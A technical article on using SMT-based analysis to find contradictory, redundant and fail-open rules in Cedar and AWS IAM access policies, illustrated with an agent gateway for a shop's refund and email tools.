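Two "implies" queries, one in each direction, are enough to compare an old policy set with a new one. If both hold, the sets are equivalent. If only one holds, the new set is either more or less permissive, depending on which one. If neither holds, each set allows something the other doesn't. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis*, which announced the open-source release of the compiler and a command-line tool, demonstrates this comparison on a photo-sharing application.

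The application's original rule lets people view any of their own photos, and any image file that isn't private. A developer splits it into a permit for owners, a permit for image files and a forbid for private photos. The tool reports that the new version is less permissive, even though it looks the same. The forbid overrides the owners' permit, so owners can't view their own private photos. Replacing the forbid with an `unless` clause on the image permit makes the new version equivalent to the original.

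### Soundness and completeness

An analysis is sound if it never reports a property as proved when some request violates it. It is complete if every violation it reports is real. The term "complete" can be misleading because it suggests that the analysis misses no violations, which is what soundness guarantees.

A small mistake in the translation can destroy either property. Backes and colleagues discuss the pattern `ab*bc`, which matches text that starts with "ab" and ends with a separate "bc". A careless translation might require only that the text start with "ab" and end with "bc". The text "abc" would then pass because it uses the same "b" twice, but it doesn't match the pattern. If the pattern is in an allow statement, the solver may report that "abc" gets through when the real engine would refuse it, a false alarm. If it is in a deny statement, the solver may report that the policy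 blocks "abc" when it doesn't, and so miss a violation.

Torlak proved the five queries sound and complete in Lean, a programming language that also checks mathematical proofs. The 2024 description of Cedar had only a pencil-and-paper proof for the translation and no method for turning the solver's answer, which assigns attributes and groups to infinitely many entities, into a finite database. Without one, nobody could prove that every reported violation corresponded to a real request.

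The theorems assume that the rules pass type-checking and that the solver is correct, because SymCert trusts its answers. They also assume that the data is well-formed, meaning that groups contain no cycles and every entity mentioned in the rules or the data exists. Torlak notes that nearly every interesting property fails if the data can omit entities that the rules refer to, because the rules then produce errors. A retailer that relies on a proof must therefore make sure its gateway supplies every record the rules need.

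"Well-formed" refers only to the rules that Cedar and the schema define, so a refund of minus 40 dollars counts as a real violation even though the tool would never pay it. Developers can exclude such results by adding constraints, as in the earlier formula, but each constraint is a further assumption. If the tool did accept negative refunds, the proof would not cover them.

An early attempt at the proof took about 8,000 lines, covered only part of the language, and was hard to maintain. Torlak then split the main theorem into two simpler ones. The first is that, for a request with no unknowns, translating a rule gives the same result as evaluating it in Cedar. The second is that filling in the unknowns before translation gives the same result as filling them in afterward. Together they imply that filling in the unknowns in any formula the compiler produces gives the same result as evaluating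 the rule in Cedar with those values. Given these two theorems, the proof of the main theorem takes four lines.

Those parts took much longer. Torlak reports that the models took 158 person-hours and 2,239 lines of code, and the proofs took 505 person-hours and 21,747 lines. The proofs exposed subtle bugs in how the compiler simplified formulas and handled errors. Once the framework existed, the five queries took less than an hour to write and seven hours to prove correct. Cedar kept changing, and a developer new to Lean later took eight days to add support for dates and times.

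In production, AWS runs a version of the analysis that its developers rewrote in Rust, a language better suited to running services. The proofs cover only the Lean version, so the developers run both versions on random inputs every day and compare the results. This testing can't prove that the versions always agree, but the method has a good record on Cedar. By 2024, the project's random testing, which mostly compared the main engine with its Lean model, had found nearly two dozen bugs.

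### Zelkova

Researchers translated access policies into formulas long before Cedar. One project converted XACML, an industry-standard policy language, into formulas whose variables could only be true or false. It checked cases only up to a limited size, so it could miss violations in larger ones.

In 2018, Backes and colleagues described Zelkova, AWS's analyzer for IAM policies. Its basic operation, like SymCert's "implies" query, checks whether one policy allows everything another allows. Users express the property they want as a second policy. For example, a university that wants its course files to be readable only from its own network can write a policy that permits reading them from that network and permits every unrelated action. If the real policy implies this one, the files can't be read from outside the network.

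One easily misread example of a bad policy lets everyone read the files for a course, except that students can't read the exam answers. Its author was thinking of students and teaching assistants, but "everyone" includes anyone on the internet, so strangers can read the exam answers and other files, such as the class roster.

Comparing IAM policies is PSPACE-complete because of the wildcards. This means it is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows moderately with the size of the input, and nobody knows an algorithm that is fast on all cases. Most real policies are much easier to compare. Backes and colleagues sampled a million questions at random from Zelkova's workload and found that it answered 99% of them within 160 milliseconds, including the time to read the policies.

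Patterns that look simple can be hard for a solver. Two widely used solvers, Z3 and CVC4, both failed to determine whether any text matches `ab*b*b*b` but not `a*b*b*b`. A person can see that the answer is no, because the second pattern only drops a requirement from the first. AWS built an extension of Z3 for such patterns, and it runs all three solvers at once and uses the first answer. In a million checks that had a satisfying answer, the extension was fastest only 525 times, but in those cases the other solvers often never finished.

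Zelkova returned "unknown" if the solvers ran out of time or a policy contained something Zelkova couldn't handle. In 2018 it answered between a few million and tens of millions of calls a day, and Torlak now says it answers a billion. If the 2018 timings still applied, about 10 million calls a day would take longer than 160 milliseconds.

Torlak classifies Zelkova's encoding as sound but not complete, so its proofs hold but some of its reported violations may not be real. Such an encoding covers every real request but also some that could never occur. This is likely with IAM because it has no equivalent of a Cedar schema, in which the author declares the shape of each request. Zelkova's formula also gives each condition its own variables for whether a value is present and what it is, so the solver may combine values that no real request would contain together. In a security check, false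 alarms waste time but are better than missed violations, which can expose data. They become a problem if there are so many that people stop investigating them.

### Timings and larger policy sets

Torlak ran a demonstration tool on all eight example applications that Cedar's developers published. The tool checked whether any rule always allowed or always denied, and whether any rule implied or was equivalent to another. It found possible mistakes in three of the applications.

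| Application | Rules | Queries | Total time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DocumentCloud | 15 | 448 | 7 |
| SalesOrgs | 10 | 318 | 4 |
| GitHub | 9 | 224 | 2 |
| TinyTodo | 7 | 195 | 4 |
| HotelChains | 6 | 198 | 3 |
| StreamingService | 6 | 117 | 2 |
| TagsNRoles | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| TaxPreparer | 2 | 7 | under 1 |

In every application, the median query took less than 20 milliseconds to generate and less than 40 to solve. The median solving time rounded to zero in four applications, probably because the compiler had already simplified most of those formulas to true or false. A low median doesn't rule out a few slow queries, but the totals limit how slow they could have been. For example, all 448 queries for DocumentCloud took 7 seconds in total, so none of them took longer than that.

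The shop's eight rules fall well within this range. A company with 50 tools could have many more rules than the largest example, and Torlak's measurements stop at 15. One concern is the time needed to compare every pair of rules. A set of 1,000 rules contains 499,500 pairs, which would take more than eight hours at 60 milliseconds each. But most of those comparisons are unnecessary, because rules for different tools never apply to the same request. If the 1,000 rules were spread evenly over 50 tools, only 9,500 pairs would remain, and checking them would take under ten minutes.

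Query times are harder to predict for a whole policy set, because each query puts all the relevant rules into a single formula. Cutler and colleagues compared complete sets before and after a rewrite for three applications, and the median times ranged from 45 to 134 milliseconds, but these sets were also small. Formulas also grow when rules mention many groups, because the compiler may add a constraint in each direction for every pair of entities in the footprint. This can add up to 90 constraints for 10 related entities and up to 9,900 for 100.

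Cedar's formulas always stay within a decidable part of logic, so a suitable procedure would eventually answer any of the five queries. But decidability puts no useful limit on how long that takes, so a deployment check needs a timeout. Experience with Zelkova suggests that complicated text patterns are more likely to cause a timeout than a large number of simple comparisons. If a query times out, the property remains unproved, and the safe response is to block the deployment until somebody simplifies the rule or examines it another way.

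## Finding contradictory and redundant rules

People use the word "contradiction" for three faults. A rule may have an impossible condition, such as requiring a tier to equal both Gold and Platinum. A forbid rule may cancel everything a permit rule allows, as R3 does to R2. In systems that treat rules as statements of fact, it may be impossible for all the statements to be true. A Cedar policy set with either of the first two faults still gives a decision on every request, though some decisions are wrong. Inconsistent statements can make every answer come out as "impossible". Redundancy is a separate defect, but repairing a contradiction can change which rules are redundant.

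### Conditions that are never or always true

To find an impossible rule like the one in AWS's example, the solver looks for a request that makes its condition true:

(tier = Gold) ∧ (tier = Platinum)

Each customer's tier is a single text value that can't equal both, so the solver returns `unsat` and the rule can never apply. This result depends on the schema as well as the rule. If each customer had a set of tiers, and the rule tested whether the set contained both, some customers could satisfy it.

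A loose schema can hide a dead rule. If the author of R4 had typed "Platnum", the rule would never permit anything, because no customer has that tier. But the schema allows any text as a tier, so the solver would return a customer of tier "Platnum" as proof that the rule can apply. Cedar has since added enumerated entity types, which let a schema list every value that exists. According to Torlak, the type-checker rejects references to values outside the list. If the shop declared its tiers this way, the type-checker would reject the misspelling before the solver ran.

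An impossible condition is easier to miss in a forbid than in a permit. It stops the forbid from ever applying, and people rarely complain about calls that succeed, whereas a permit that never applies makes the gateway refuse calls it should allow, and somebody eventually complains. The "denies all" query can't find an impossible condition in a forbid, because a set containing only forbids denies every request anyway. Cedar's documentation therefore has separate queries for whether a rule matches a request, meaning that its scope and conditions are true. One of these, "never matches", finds impossible conditions in both permits and forbids. AWS's open-source analysis tool lists impossible conditions only for permits, but version 4.11.1 of Cedar's command-line tool can run "never matches" on any rule.

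The opposite mistake is a condition that excludes nothing. AWS gives the example of a rule that permits bulk discounts if the order has at least 100 items, if it has fewer than 100, or if the customer is Platinum. Every order meets one of the first two tests, so the customer's tier makes no difference. The "always matches" query detects this by searching for an order that fails the condition and finding none. R1 and R8 also match every call to their tools, but they plainly have no conditions. A rule whose conditions exclude nothing is more suspicious, because its author presumably meant them to exclude something.

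The schema can hide this mistake too. A permit for refunds of at least 1 dollar would cover every refund the shop's tool accepts, but the solver would still find an exception, a refund of 0 dollars, unless the developer added the tool's minimum as a constraint.

### Permits that a forbid cancels

A forbid cancels a permit if every request that matches the permit also matches the forbid. The earlier formula R2 ∧ ¬R3 tests for this, and Cedar calls this query "matches implies". The plain "implies" query would not reveal the cancellation, because it compares what the rules allow. R3 on its own allows nothing, so it trivially implies R2. R2 on its own allows a 50-dollar refund to a Gold customer, so it does not imply R3.

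When forbids cancel a permit completely, it is nearly always a mistake, since nobody writes a permit intending it to do nothing. Partial overlap is usually deliberate, as with R7 and R8. A forbid must overlap some permit to have any effect, because default deny already refuses requests that no permit matches. A checker that reported every overlap would therefore report every forbid that has an effect. Ping Identity's commercial policy tool reports only "real" conflicts, such as one policy permitting access and another denying it under the same conditions.

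Some partial overlaps are still mistakes, like the forbid in AWS's photo-sharing example that stopped owners from seeing their own private photos. R3 and R4 overlap in a similar way. R4 permits Platinum refunds of up to 1,000 dollars, and R3 blocks those below 500, so a Platinum customer can get 600 dollars back for a television but not 50 for a toaster. The cancellation query doesn't report this because R3 cancels only part of R4. To find it, the shop has to state an expectation, such as "some Platinum refund under 100 dollars goes through", and have the solver search for such a refund.

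Records of past calls can also reveal a forbid rule that is too broad. *NOMOS* replays its rules over transcripts of an agent that ran without them, and counts the calls each rule would have refused in runs where the agent succeeded. It flags a rule that would have refused at least 90% of the calls to a tool. One rule reached 95.9% during development. In the airline and retail evaluations, the highest figure was 83.3%, for a tool with only six calls. Because a replay covers only recorded calls, it can flag a suspicious rule but can't show that a rule isn't too broad.

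*NOMOS* also describes a kind of cancellation that the solver queries would miss. A language model turned the clause "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool until the agent had verified the user's identity. The blocked tools included the two lookups that perform the verification, so no conversation could proceed. A solver checking whether this rule cancels the permit for lookups would find that it doesn't, because the rules allow lookups once the user is verified. But the agent can never verify the user, so it can never make those lookups. *NOMOS* finds such deadlocks with a separate check for rules that block the tools needed to satisfy them.

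### Rulebooks that cannot all be true

Cedar can tolerate contradictions because a forbid always beats a permit, which leaves exactly one decision for each request. Amazon Bedrock's Automated Reasoning checks, which compare a model's answers with a company's written policy, have no such tiebreaker. Their rules are logical statements that the checker assumes are true. AWS's *Troubleshoot and refine your Automated Reasoning policy* gives an example of two that conflict, in which `=>` means "if ... then":

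- Rule A: `(=> isFullTime eligibleForLeave)`
- Rule B: `(=> (<= tenureMonths 6) (not eligibleForLeave))`

A full-time employee who started three months ago is eligible under Rule A and ineligible under Rule B. In ordinary logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so a naive checker could prove any claim about this employee. Bedrock's checker returns IMPOSSIBLE instead.

AWS's documentation is inconsistent about which requests return IMPOSSIBLE when rules conflict. Its troubleshooting guide limits the result to requests that "involve the conflicting rules", while *Use Kiro CLI with an Automated Reasoning policy* warns of it for "all validation requests". The narrower description fits Rules A and B. Both can be true of a full-time employee with two years' service, so the checker can still check requests about that person. The broader description fits a pair of unconditional rules, one making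 everyone eligible and the other making everyone ineligible. No employee could satisfy both, so every request would return IMPOSSIBLE.

Rules A and B can also produce a wrong answer without any IMPOSSIBLE result. Together they imply that every full-time employee has worked at the company for more than six months. If a model said this to a full-time employee who hadn't mentioned a start date, the claim would count as valid because it follows from the rules.

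A rule without a condition can cause problems on its own. If the rulebook contains `(= eligibleForLeave true)`, the result is IMPOSSIBLE for any input in which somebody is not eligible. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* describes unconditional rules as appropriate for facts that are always true, such as an account balance never being negative.

The checker helps policy writers trace these problems. AWS's *GuardrailAutomatedReasoningImpossibleFinding* specifies a field that lists the contradicting rules and a separate warning for input that contradicts itself, such as a user's claim to be both full-time and part-time. Bedrock also produces a quality report each time it builds a policy. Before anyone sends a request, the report lists conflicting rules, unused variables, and groups of rules that share no variables with each other. Two such groups may cover unrelated topics, or they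 may use different names for the same thing.

AWS suggests repairing the example by merging the rules into one that makes full-time employees eligible after more than six months. The merged rule alone doesn't exclude newcomers, because an "if ... then" statement implies nothing when its condition is false. An author who wants to exclude them should also keep Rule B, which no longer conflicts with anything.

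*Executable Governance for AI* (2025) applies a similar test to rules that a language model extracts from policy documents. It uses an SMT solver to look for pairs of rules with overlapping scopes where one requires what the other forbids. Even a partial overlap between such rules is a fault, because nobody can comply with both in the cases they share.

### Repairing the refund rules in order

R4 makes R5 redundant, and R3 cancels R5 because every refund R5 permits is under 500 dollars. Correcting R3 fixes the cancellation but leaves R5 redundant.

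Suppose the shop investigates and concludes that R3 should have forbidden Gold refunds of 500 dollars or more. Its author reversed the comparison and included Platinum by mistake. The correction has these effects:

| Refund | Permits that match | With R3 as written | With R3 corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold, 1 to 99 dollars | R2 | deny | allow |
| Gold, 100 dollars or more | none | deny | deny |
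| Platinum, 1 to 200 dollars | R4, R5 | deny | allow |
| Platinum, 201 to 499 dollars | R4 | deny | allow |
| Platinum, 500 to 1,000 dollars | R4 | allow | allow |
| Platinum, over 1,000 dollars | none | deny | deny |

R2 now works, and R5 still adds nothing to R4.

The shop should correct R3 and rerun the redundancy check before removing any redundant rules. With R3 as written, deleting R2 and R5 changes no decision, so an automatic cleanup would delete both. If somebody corrected R3 later, Gold customers would still get no refunds, because the rule that allowed those refunds would be gone.

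Research on firewalls supports this order. In a firewall, a rule is "shadowed" if rules with higher priority match all its traffic. *Aggregating and Deploying Network Access Control Policies* (2008) defines a redundant rule as one that no other rules shadow and whose removal changes nothing. By that definition, R5 is shadowed until the shop corrects R3, and only then becomes redundant. (AWS's analysis tool uses "shadowed" differently, for a permit that adds nothing to another permit. It would call R5 shadowed by R4.)

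The algorithm in *Misconfiguration Management of Network Security Components* (2019) also handles shadowed rules before redundant ones, but it deletes the shadowed rules. This keeps the firewall's behavior the same, which is useful only if that behavior was right. Deleting R2 would shorten the policy set, but the set would still refuse every Gold customer.

### Comparing pairs and testing the whole set

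A checker can look for these defects by comparing rules two at a time or by testing each rule against the whole set. The shop has seven pairs of rules that cover the same tool, six for refunds and one for email. Each pair of permits needs two "implies" queries, one in each direction, and each permit paired with a forbid needs one "matches implies" query. That makes ten queries, three of which reveal defects. R5 implies R4, and R3 cancels both R2 and R5.

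The whole-set method removes one rule at a time and checks whether the remaining rules are equivalent to the original set. It needs eight queries for the shop, one for each rule. For a set of 1,000 rules that all concern the same tool, the pairwise method could need up to 999,000 queries, while the whole-set method would need only 1,000. But each of its queries is larger because it contains every rule for the tool.

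| Defect | Query | Number of queries |
|---|---|---|
| Condition that is never true | the rule never matches | one per rule |
| Condition that is always true | the rule always matches | one per rule |
| Permit cancelled by one forbid | matching the permit implies matching the forbid | one per permit and forbid |
| Permit cancelled by several forbids together | the permit and all forbids together deny everything | one per permit |
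| Permit that adds nothing to another permit | one permit implies the other | two per pair of permits |
| Any redundant rule | the set is equivalent with and without the rule | one per rule |

Cedar's command-line tool runs each query for one combination of principal type, action and resource type, so a rule that covers several tools needs several runs. Such a rule is dead only if it has no effect in any of those runs. R2, for example, never matches a call to `SendEmail`, but that isn't a defect. The command-line tool also ignores policy templates, which are rules with blanks for an application to fill in later, and prints a warning when it finds any.

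Pairwise comparison misses defects that involve several rules together. Suppose the shop split R4 into one permit for Platinum refunds up to 100 dollars and another for 101 to 1,000. Neither permit would cover all of R5, which goes up to 200, but the two together would. A forbid on refunds under 50 dollars and another on refunds from 50 to 499 could also cancel R2 together, although neither would alone. The removal test finds both defects.

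Firewall researchers ran into the same limitation. *Applying static code analysis to firewall policies* (2011) summarizes Al-Shaer and Hamed's definition of redundancy, which compares a rule with one other rule. *Classification and Analysis of Communication Protection Policy Anomalies* (2017) credits Basile and colleagues with extending this work to anomalies among more than two rules.

Comparing the text of rules takes less computation but finds less. *Executable Governance for AI* merges duplicates partly by giving each rule a signature based on its scope, conditions, exceptions and other parts. This works for repeated rules, but R4 and R5 would have different signatures because their limits differ.

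Acting on all the removal test's results at once can be a mistake. If the shop raised R5's limit to 1,000 dollars, R4 and R5 would be identical, and the test would report each as redundant. Deleting both would leave Platinum customers with no refunds, so it's safer to delete one rule and run the test again.

### Locating the responsible rule

The removal test shows that R2 does nothing, but it doesn't identify R3 as the cause. One solution is to run pairwise queries only on the rules that the removal test reports. Many solvers can also list which parts of a formula they used to reach `unsat`, which narrows the search.

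Balasubramaniam and Fong (2013), in *A White-Box Policy Analysis and its Efficient Implementation*, designed a query for this purpose called Decision in Context. They observed that most existing analyses treated a policy as a black box, which could reveal a wrong decision without showing which part of the policy produced it. Their query has the form

DIC(policy, part, decisions)

The solver looks for a request that makes the engine reach the named part while evaluating the whole policy, and makes that part return one of the listed decisions. The possible decisions are permit, deny, not applicable and indeterminate.

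The query is for XACML-style policies, in which large policies contain smaller ones and a combining method settles disagreements. Under "deny overrides", for example, the engine evaluates the parts in order and stops at the first denial. Balasubramaniam and Fong call a part dead if the engine never reaches it. The test for a dead part therefore lists all four decisions in the query and checks whether any request satisfies it.

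That test would not catch R2. Suppose the shop put R3 and R2 in that order under "deny overrides". For a 600-dollar refund to a Gold customer, R3 doesn't apply, so the engine moves on to R2 and finds that it doesn't apply either. The engine has reached R2, which means that R2 isn't dead by their definition. A narrower query works better:

DIC(refund rules, R2, {permit})

No request satisfies this one, because R3 stops the engine before R2 can permit anything. To find the cause, an analyst can set the request to a 50-dollar refund to a Gold customer and query each rule for a denial, which only R3 returns.

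The problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, but standard solvers can solve it. Policies that combine decisions by majority vote are the hardest for a simple translation, which has to list every winning combination of votes. Balasubramaniam and Fong avoided this by representing votes as zeros and ones that the solver adds up. Cedar has no voting, so it doesn't have this problem.

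Cedar's rules have no order either, so the engine doesn't "reach" them in sequence. The equivalent query is whether any request matches R2 and no forbid. If none does, a developer can remove the forbids one at a time to see which removal lets R2 take effect. This identifies two forbids that cancel R2 jointly, because removing either one allows some refunds. It fails if two forbids each cancel R2 completely, since removing one leaves the other in place. Pairwise queries, which check R2 against one forbid at a time, identify both forbids in that case, so a thorough tool would use both methods.

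### Defects in Cedar's example applications

Torlak's demonstration tool reported two findings in each of DocumentCloud, SalesOrgs and TinyTodo, and none in the other five applications. Torlak describes the problems as unintended shadowing and redundancy. The three applications with findings have 32 of the 57 rules across all eight.

Cedar's developers published these applications as examples, so they knew the language well and expected other people to read their rules. Six findings are notable in that context, but eight small applications are a poor basis for estimating how common such defects are elsewhere. Working policy sets may well have more, because people revise them repeatedly, and Balasubramaniam and Fong name revision as one cause of dead policies. The tool also compared rules only in pairs, so it would have missed defects that involve three or more.

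There is even less evidence about agents' rules. *NOMOS* notes that FORGE, a system that compiles written policies for agents, offers checks for contradiction and redundancy but reports no figures on how often they find anything. In *NOMOS*'s own tests, a leading language model produced 91 candidate rules. Six read an argument that their tool doesn't accept, and one more was impossible to satisfy in its domain. Those results come from a single experiment and don't include rules that cancel or repeat each other.

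### When to keep a redundant rule

The corrected R3 is redundant. It forbids Gold refunds of 500 dollars or more, but R2 permits Gold refunds only up to 99 dollars, and no other rule permits them. The removal test would report R3, but the shop has a good reason to keep it, because if somebody later adds a permit for Gold refunds of up to 700 dollars, R3 will still block those of 500 or more.

AWS's *Policy create and update* includes a similar example, a rule that forbids refunds above 1,000 dollars. Adding it to the shop's policies would change nothing today, because R4 already limits refunds to 1,000 dollars. It would still block refunds above that amount if someone accidentally raised R4's limit.

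Redundant permits are riskier than redundant forbids because, when other rules change, a leftover permit such as R5 can only make the policy set looser, while a leftover forbid can only make it stricter. A leftover forbid can still block legitimate refunds. If the shop deliberately raised the Gold limit to 700 dollars, the corrected R3 would refuse some of the newly allowed refunds until somebody worked out why. A sensible default is to keep a redundant forbid if someone can explain what it protects against, and to delete a redundant permit unless someone can explain why it's there.

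A permit that the solver reports as redundant may still be needed later. For example, R4 could be a holiday offer and R5 the permanent rule. If R4's condition didn't include the offer's end date, the solver would report R5 as redundant, and deleting R5 would leave Platinum customers without refunds once the shop withdrew R4. Adding the end date to the condition would prevent the report, because R5 would then make a difference after that date.

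A redundant rule can also be evidence of a mistake in another rule. Whoever wrote R5 apparently thought that Platinum refunds should stop at 200 dollars. If that limit is correct, R4's limit of 1,000 dollars is the error, and deleting R5 would remove the evidence of it. R5 might also have been meant for Gold customers. The solver can't determine which is true, so the shop should find out why R5 exists before deleting it.

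AgentCore doesn't let policy authors accept one finding and reject the rest. According to AWS, the default mode, `FAIL_ON_ANY_FINDINGS`, rejects a new rule if the analysis finds any problem, while `IGNORE_ALL_FINDINGS` accepts the rule regardless. A team that uses the second mode to keep a deliberately redundant `forbid` rule would also let through a mistake in that rule, such as a condition that can never be true. The team can reduce that risk by first running Cedar's own queries on the rule and reviewing each result.

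## Finding fail-open gaps

The queries for contradictions and redundancy don't flag R7 or R8, even though together these rules let through a message with no recipient domain. To find such a gap, a developer has to look for requests that the rules' author never thought about.

### Where gaps come from

Some systems allow any request that no rule mentions. Cedar refuses such requests and has no setting to change this, but the software around Cedar can override this. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, checks each tool call against Cedar rules and relies on the developer's functions to look up the user's identity and role. If one of those functions crashes, the toolkit normally passes the error on to the application, but if the developer has chosen the `proceed` option, the call goes ahead.

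A broad permit has much the same effect as a default of allow. HKU SPACE's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, a repost of an AWS tutorial, begins an insurer's policy set with a permit for every tool on the gateway. It then forbids policyholders from using the claims summary tool. If the insurer connects another tool, every user can call it until someone adds a policy forbidding it. A permit for a group of tools carries the same risk, because AgentCore puts every tool in a group named `CallTool`, according to AWS's *Schema constraints*.

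A solver can't check calls to a tool that isn't in the schema. One workaround is to add a made-up tool to the schema, in the usual group, and check whether the rules deny every call to it. The shop's eight rules pass this test because each names a single tool.

A rule that permits everything except a named value can fail open when that value is spelled differently. R6 permits changes to any field except `email`, but Cedar compares text exactly, so it treats `Email` as a different field. If the customer database ignores capitalization, the agent can use `Email` to change a customer's email address. The Strands Agents documentation includes a similar rule, which permits deploying software when the environment is not "production". A helper function fills in "unknown" if the application doesn't specify an environment, so an agent could deploy to production in that case, or if the application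 called it "prod".

A solver won't find the gap in R6 if the invariant also covers only the spelling `email`. R6 as written satisfies "No allowed call changes the field `email`". The invariant should instead list the fields the agent may change, such as name and phone number, so that the solver can return `Email` as a violation. Rules are also safer when they list what is allowed. One of AWS's *Common policy patterns* permits a shipping quote only if the country is "US", "CA" or "MX", so an unexpected spelling leads to a refusal. Cedar's security guidance also advises applications to normalize data, for example by converting it to lower case, before calling the engine.

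Rules that cover different ranges can leave a gap between them. Suppose the shop forbids refunds under 500 dollars without a receipt and refunds over 500 dollars without a manager's approval. A Platinum refund of exactly 500 dollars needs neither, and R4 permits it. The solver finds this case if the shop writes the invariant "every allowed refund has a receipt or an approval". A gap between two permits does less damage because default deny refuses any request that neither permit covers.

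### How Cedar treats errors and missing data

A Cedar rule affects a decision only if it evaluates to true, so an error has the same effect as false. The source code of Cedar's engine contains no other way of handling errors, although the developers debated alternatives.

One Cloud Please's *Cedar: Avoiding the cracks* (2023), a blog post by an engineer, shows how this can open a gap. A company permits connections to all its servers, then forbids connections to the admin server unless `context.viaAdminNetwork == true`. The application sets that field to true for calls from the admin network and leaves it out of all other calls. When somebody connects to the admin server from outside that network, the forbid rule causes an error because the field is missing. Cedar skips the rule, and the broad permit allows the connection.

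The blog post repairs the rule with a guard, a test that the field exists before the rule reads it:

```
unless {
  context has viaAdminNetwork &&
  context.viaAdminNetwork == true
}
```

The exception is now false for a call without the field, so the forbid applies. But a guard in a `when` clause works the other way round. This table shows what each kind of rule does when the field is missing:

| Rule | No guard | Guard in `when` | Guard in `unless` |
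|---|---|---|---|
| permit | fails, grants nothing | false, grants nothing | true, grants access |
| forbid | fails, blocks nothing | false, blocks nothing | true, blocks the call |

Cedar's validator rejects the unguarded rules and accepts the guarded ones, including a permit and a forbid that fail open.

AWS's published pattern for blocking a suspended user at an agent gateway can fail open. It forbids access when the login token has a username and that username is "suspended-user", so a token without a username gets past it. This is a risk if the company's login system issues such tokens, and a second rule forbidding access to anyone without a username would remove it.

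Some errors can still occur after validation, such as a sum too large for 64 bits. Cedar's symbolic compiler has a query that checks for these errors without needing an invariant. The query either shows that a rule never fails on well-formed data or returns an input that makes it fail. Cedar's developers have proved that every failure it finds can actually occur.

Suppose the shop forbids refunds when the amount plus shipping exceeds 500 dollars. The query could return an amount so close to the 64-bit limit that the addition overflows, causing an error that makes Cedar skip the forbid. This would do no harm at the shop, because no permit covers a refund that large. An error in a forbid becomes a gap only if some permit matches the same request, so a developer should check the permits before treating the error as urgent.

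Ordinary tests can miss errors because Cedar stops evaluating an "or" once its left side is true. In another example from One Cloud Please, a rule permits logins from the company's primary site or by an emergency account, but the author misspelled the attribute that identifies the account. Nobody notices the typo while logins from the primary site work. If the site goes down, the rule fails and locks out the emergency account. The same typo in a forbid rule could let calls through. Validating the rules against a schema catches the typo in both cases.

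### The gap in R7 and R8

In full Cedar syntax, R7 looks like this:

```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"SendEmail",
  resource
)
when {
  context.input has domain &&
  context.input.domain != "shop.example"
};
```

The rule is well typed and never fails. It is also a forbid with its guard in `when`, so it blocks nothing if the domain is missing. Writing *p* for "the call gives a domain", the translation is

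- R7 = *p* ∧ (domain ≠ shop.example)
- R8 = true
- allowed = R8 ∧ ¬R7 = ¬*p* ∨ (domain = shop.example)

The shop wants its agent's mail to stay in-house, which gives the invariant "every email the gateway allows has the recipient domain shop.example". The solver looks for an allowed request that breaks it:

(¬*p* ∨ domain = shop.example) ∧ ¬(*p* ∧ domain = shop.example)

This simplifies to ¬*p*, so the only violations are messages without a domain. The solver returns one as a counterexample, such as a `SendEmail` call with an empty body and no domain. To run the check with Cedar's tools, the shop can write the invariant as a separate policy set with a single permit for calls whose domain is present and equal to shop.example. It can then use the "implies" query to check whether that set allows everything R7 and R8 allow together.

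The counterexample proves that the gateway forwards the call, but the email tool determines where the message goes. If the tool falls back on an address in the customer's record, the message leaves the shop.

Moving the guard to an `unless` clause closes the gap:

```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"SendEmail",
  resource
)
unless {
  context.input has domain &&
  context.input.domain == "shop.example"
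};
```

The gateway now allows an email only if *p* ∧ (domain = shop.example) is true, and the solver returns `unsat` for the invariant.

The shop could also leave R7 unchanged and put the same condition on R8, so that default deny refused everything else. This would close the gap for now, but a later permit for email could reopen it, whereas no permit can override the new R7. The shop could instead make the domain a required argument of the tool, which would remove the question mark from the schema. The solver would then no longer consider messages without a domain, but its result would hold only if the gateway rejects calls that don't fit the schema.

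### Missing keys in AWS IAM

IAM policies have similar traps. IAM calls each piece of data about a request a condition key. If a key is missing, a test of that key is true or false depending on the operator, and IAM raises no error. The results below come from AWS's *IAM JSON policy elements* and *Single-valued vs. multivalued context keys*.

| Test | Result if the key is missing | In an Allow | In a Deny |
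|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, such as `StringEquals` or `Bool` | false | grants nothing | blocks nothing |
| Negated, such as `StringNotEquals` | true | grants access | blocks the request |
| Ending in `IfExists` | true | grants access | blocks the request |
| Starting with `ForAllValues` | true | grants access | blocks the request |
| Starting with `ForAnyValue` | false | grants nothing | blocks nothing |

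Every test in the table fails open under one of the two effects, Allow or Deny. For example, AWS shows a Deny that uses a `Bool` test for a secure connection to stop people copying stored files over an unencrypted one. If the request carries no information about the connection, the Deny doesn't apply. Another AWS example uses `IfExists` to test for both an approved range of network addresses and an approved private network. A request that carries neither key meets this condition, so an Allow that used it would grant access without checking either.

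AWS recommends adding a `Null` test, which checks whether the condition key exists. In an Allow, the test can go in the same statement. A Deny needs a separate statement for requests without the key, because a statement applies only when all its conditions hold.

AWS's documentation gets one of these cases wrong. Its example uses a negated `ForAllValues` test in a Deny statement for storage outside a company's chosen units, and the table lists "no match" for a missing key. Under the general rule on the same page, a missing key does match. The other two results in the table also look reversed, so anyone relying on this pattern should test it.

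R7 would have no gap in IAM, because a Deny with `StringNotEquals` applies even when the domain is missing. Cedar's validator requires the author to add a guard, and putting it in the obvious place makes the rule fail open. Moving a rule from IAM to Cedar with the same wording can therefore remove part of its protection.

### Searching without an invariant

If nobody has written down what the rules should achieve, a developer can start by checking that leaving out optional data doesn't turn a refusal into an approval. Nearly every policy set should have this property. To check it for the recipient domain, the developer makes a copy of the rules in which `context.input has domain` is always false, so the copy treats every request as if it had no domain. The "implies" query then checks whether the original rules allow everything the copy allows.

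For the shop, the copy allows a message to partner.example that the original refuses, because R7 never applies in the copy. The agent could get the refused message past the gateway by omitting the domain. The same test for the customer's tier shows no such gap, because the copy allows no refunds.

This method produces some false alarms. For example, if a rule forbids orders that use an expired voucher, an order with no voucher should still be accepted. But there are usually few enough optional fields for a person to review each result. Ping Identity's policy tool has a related analysis called Failure Impact, which highlights outside data sources whose failure might change a decision.

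### Summarizing who has access

Another approach is to describe what the rules allow and have a person look for anything unexpected. Backes, Berrueco and colleagues developed this method for AWS in *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies* because customers found it hard to turn "is my policy correct?" into a precise query. Their tool instead shows who has access. It became the engine of IAM Access Analyzer, which AWS launched in December 2019.

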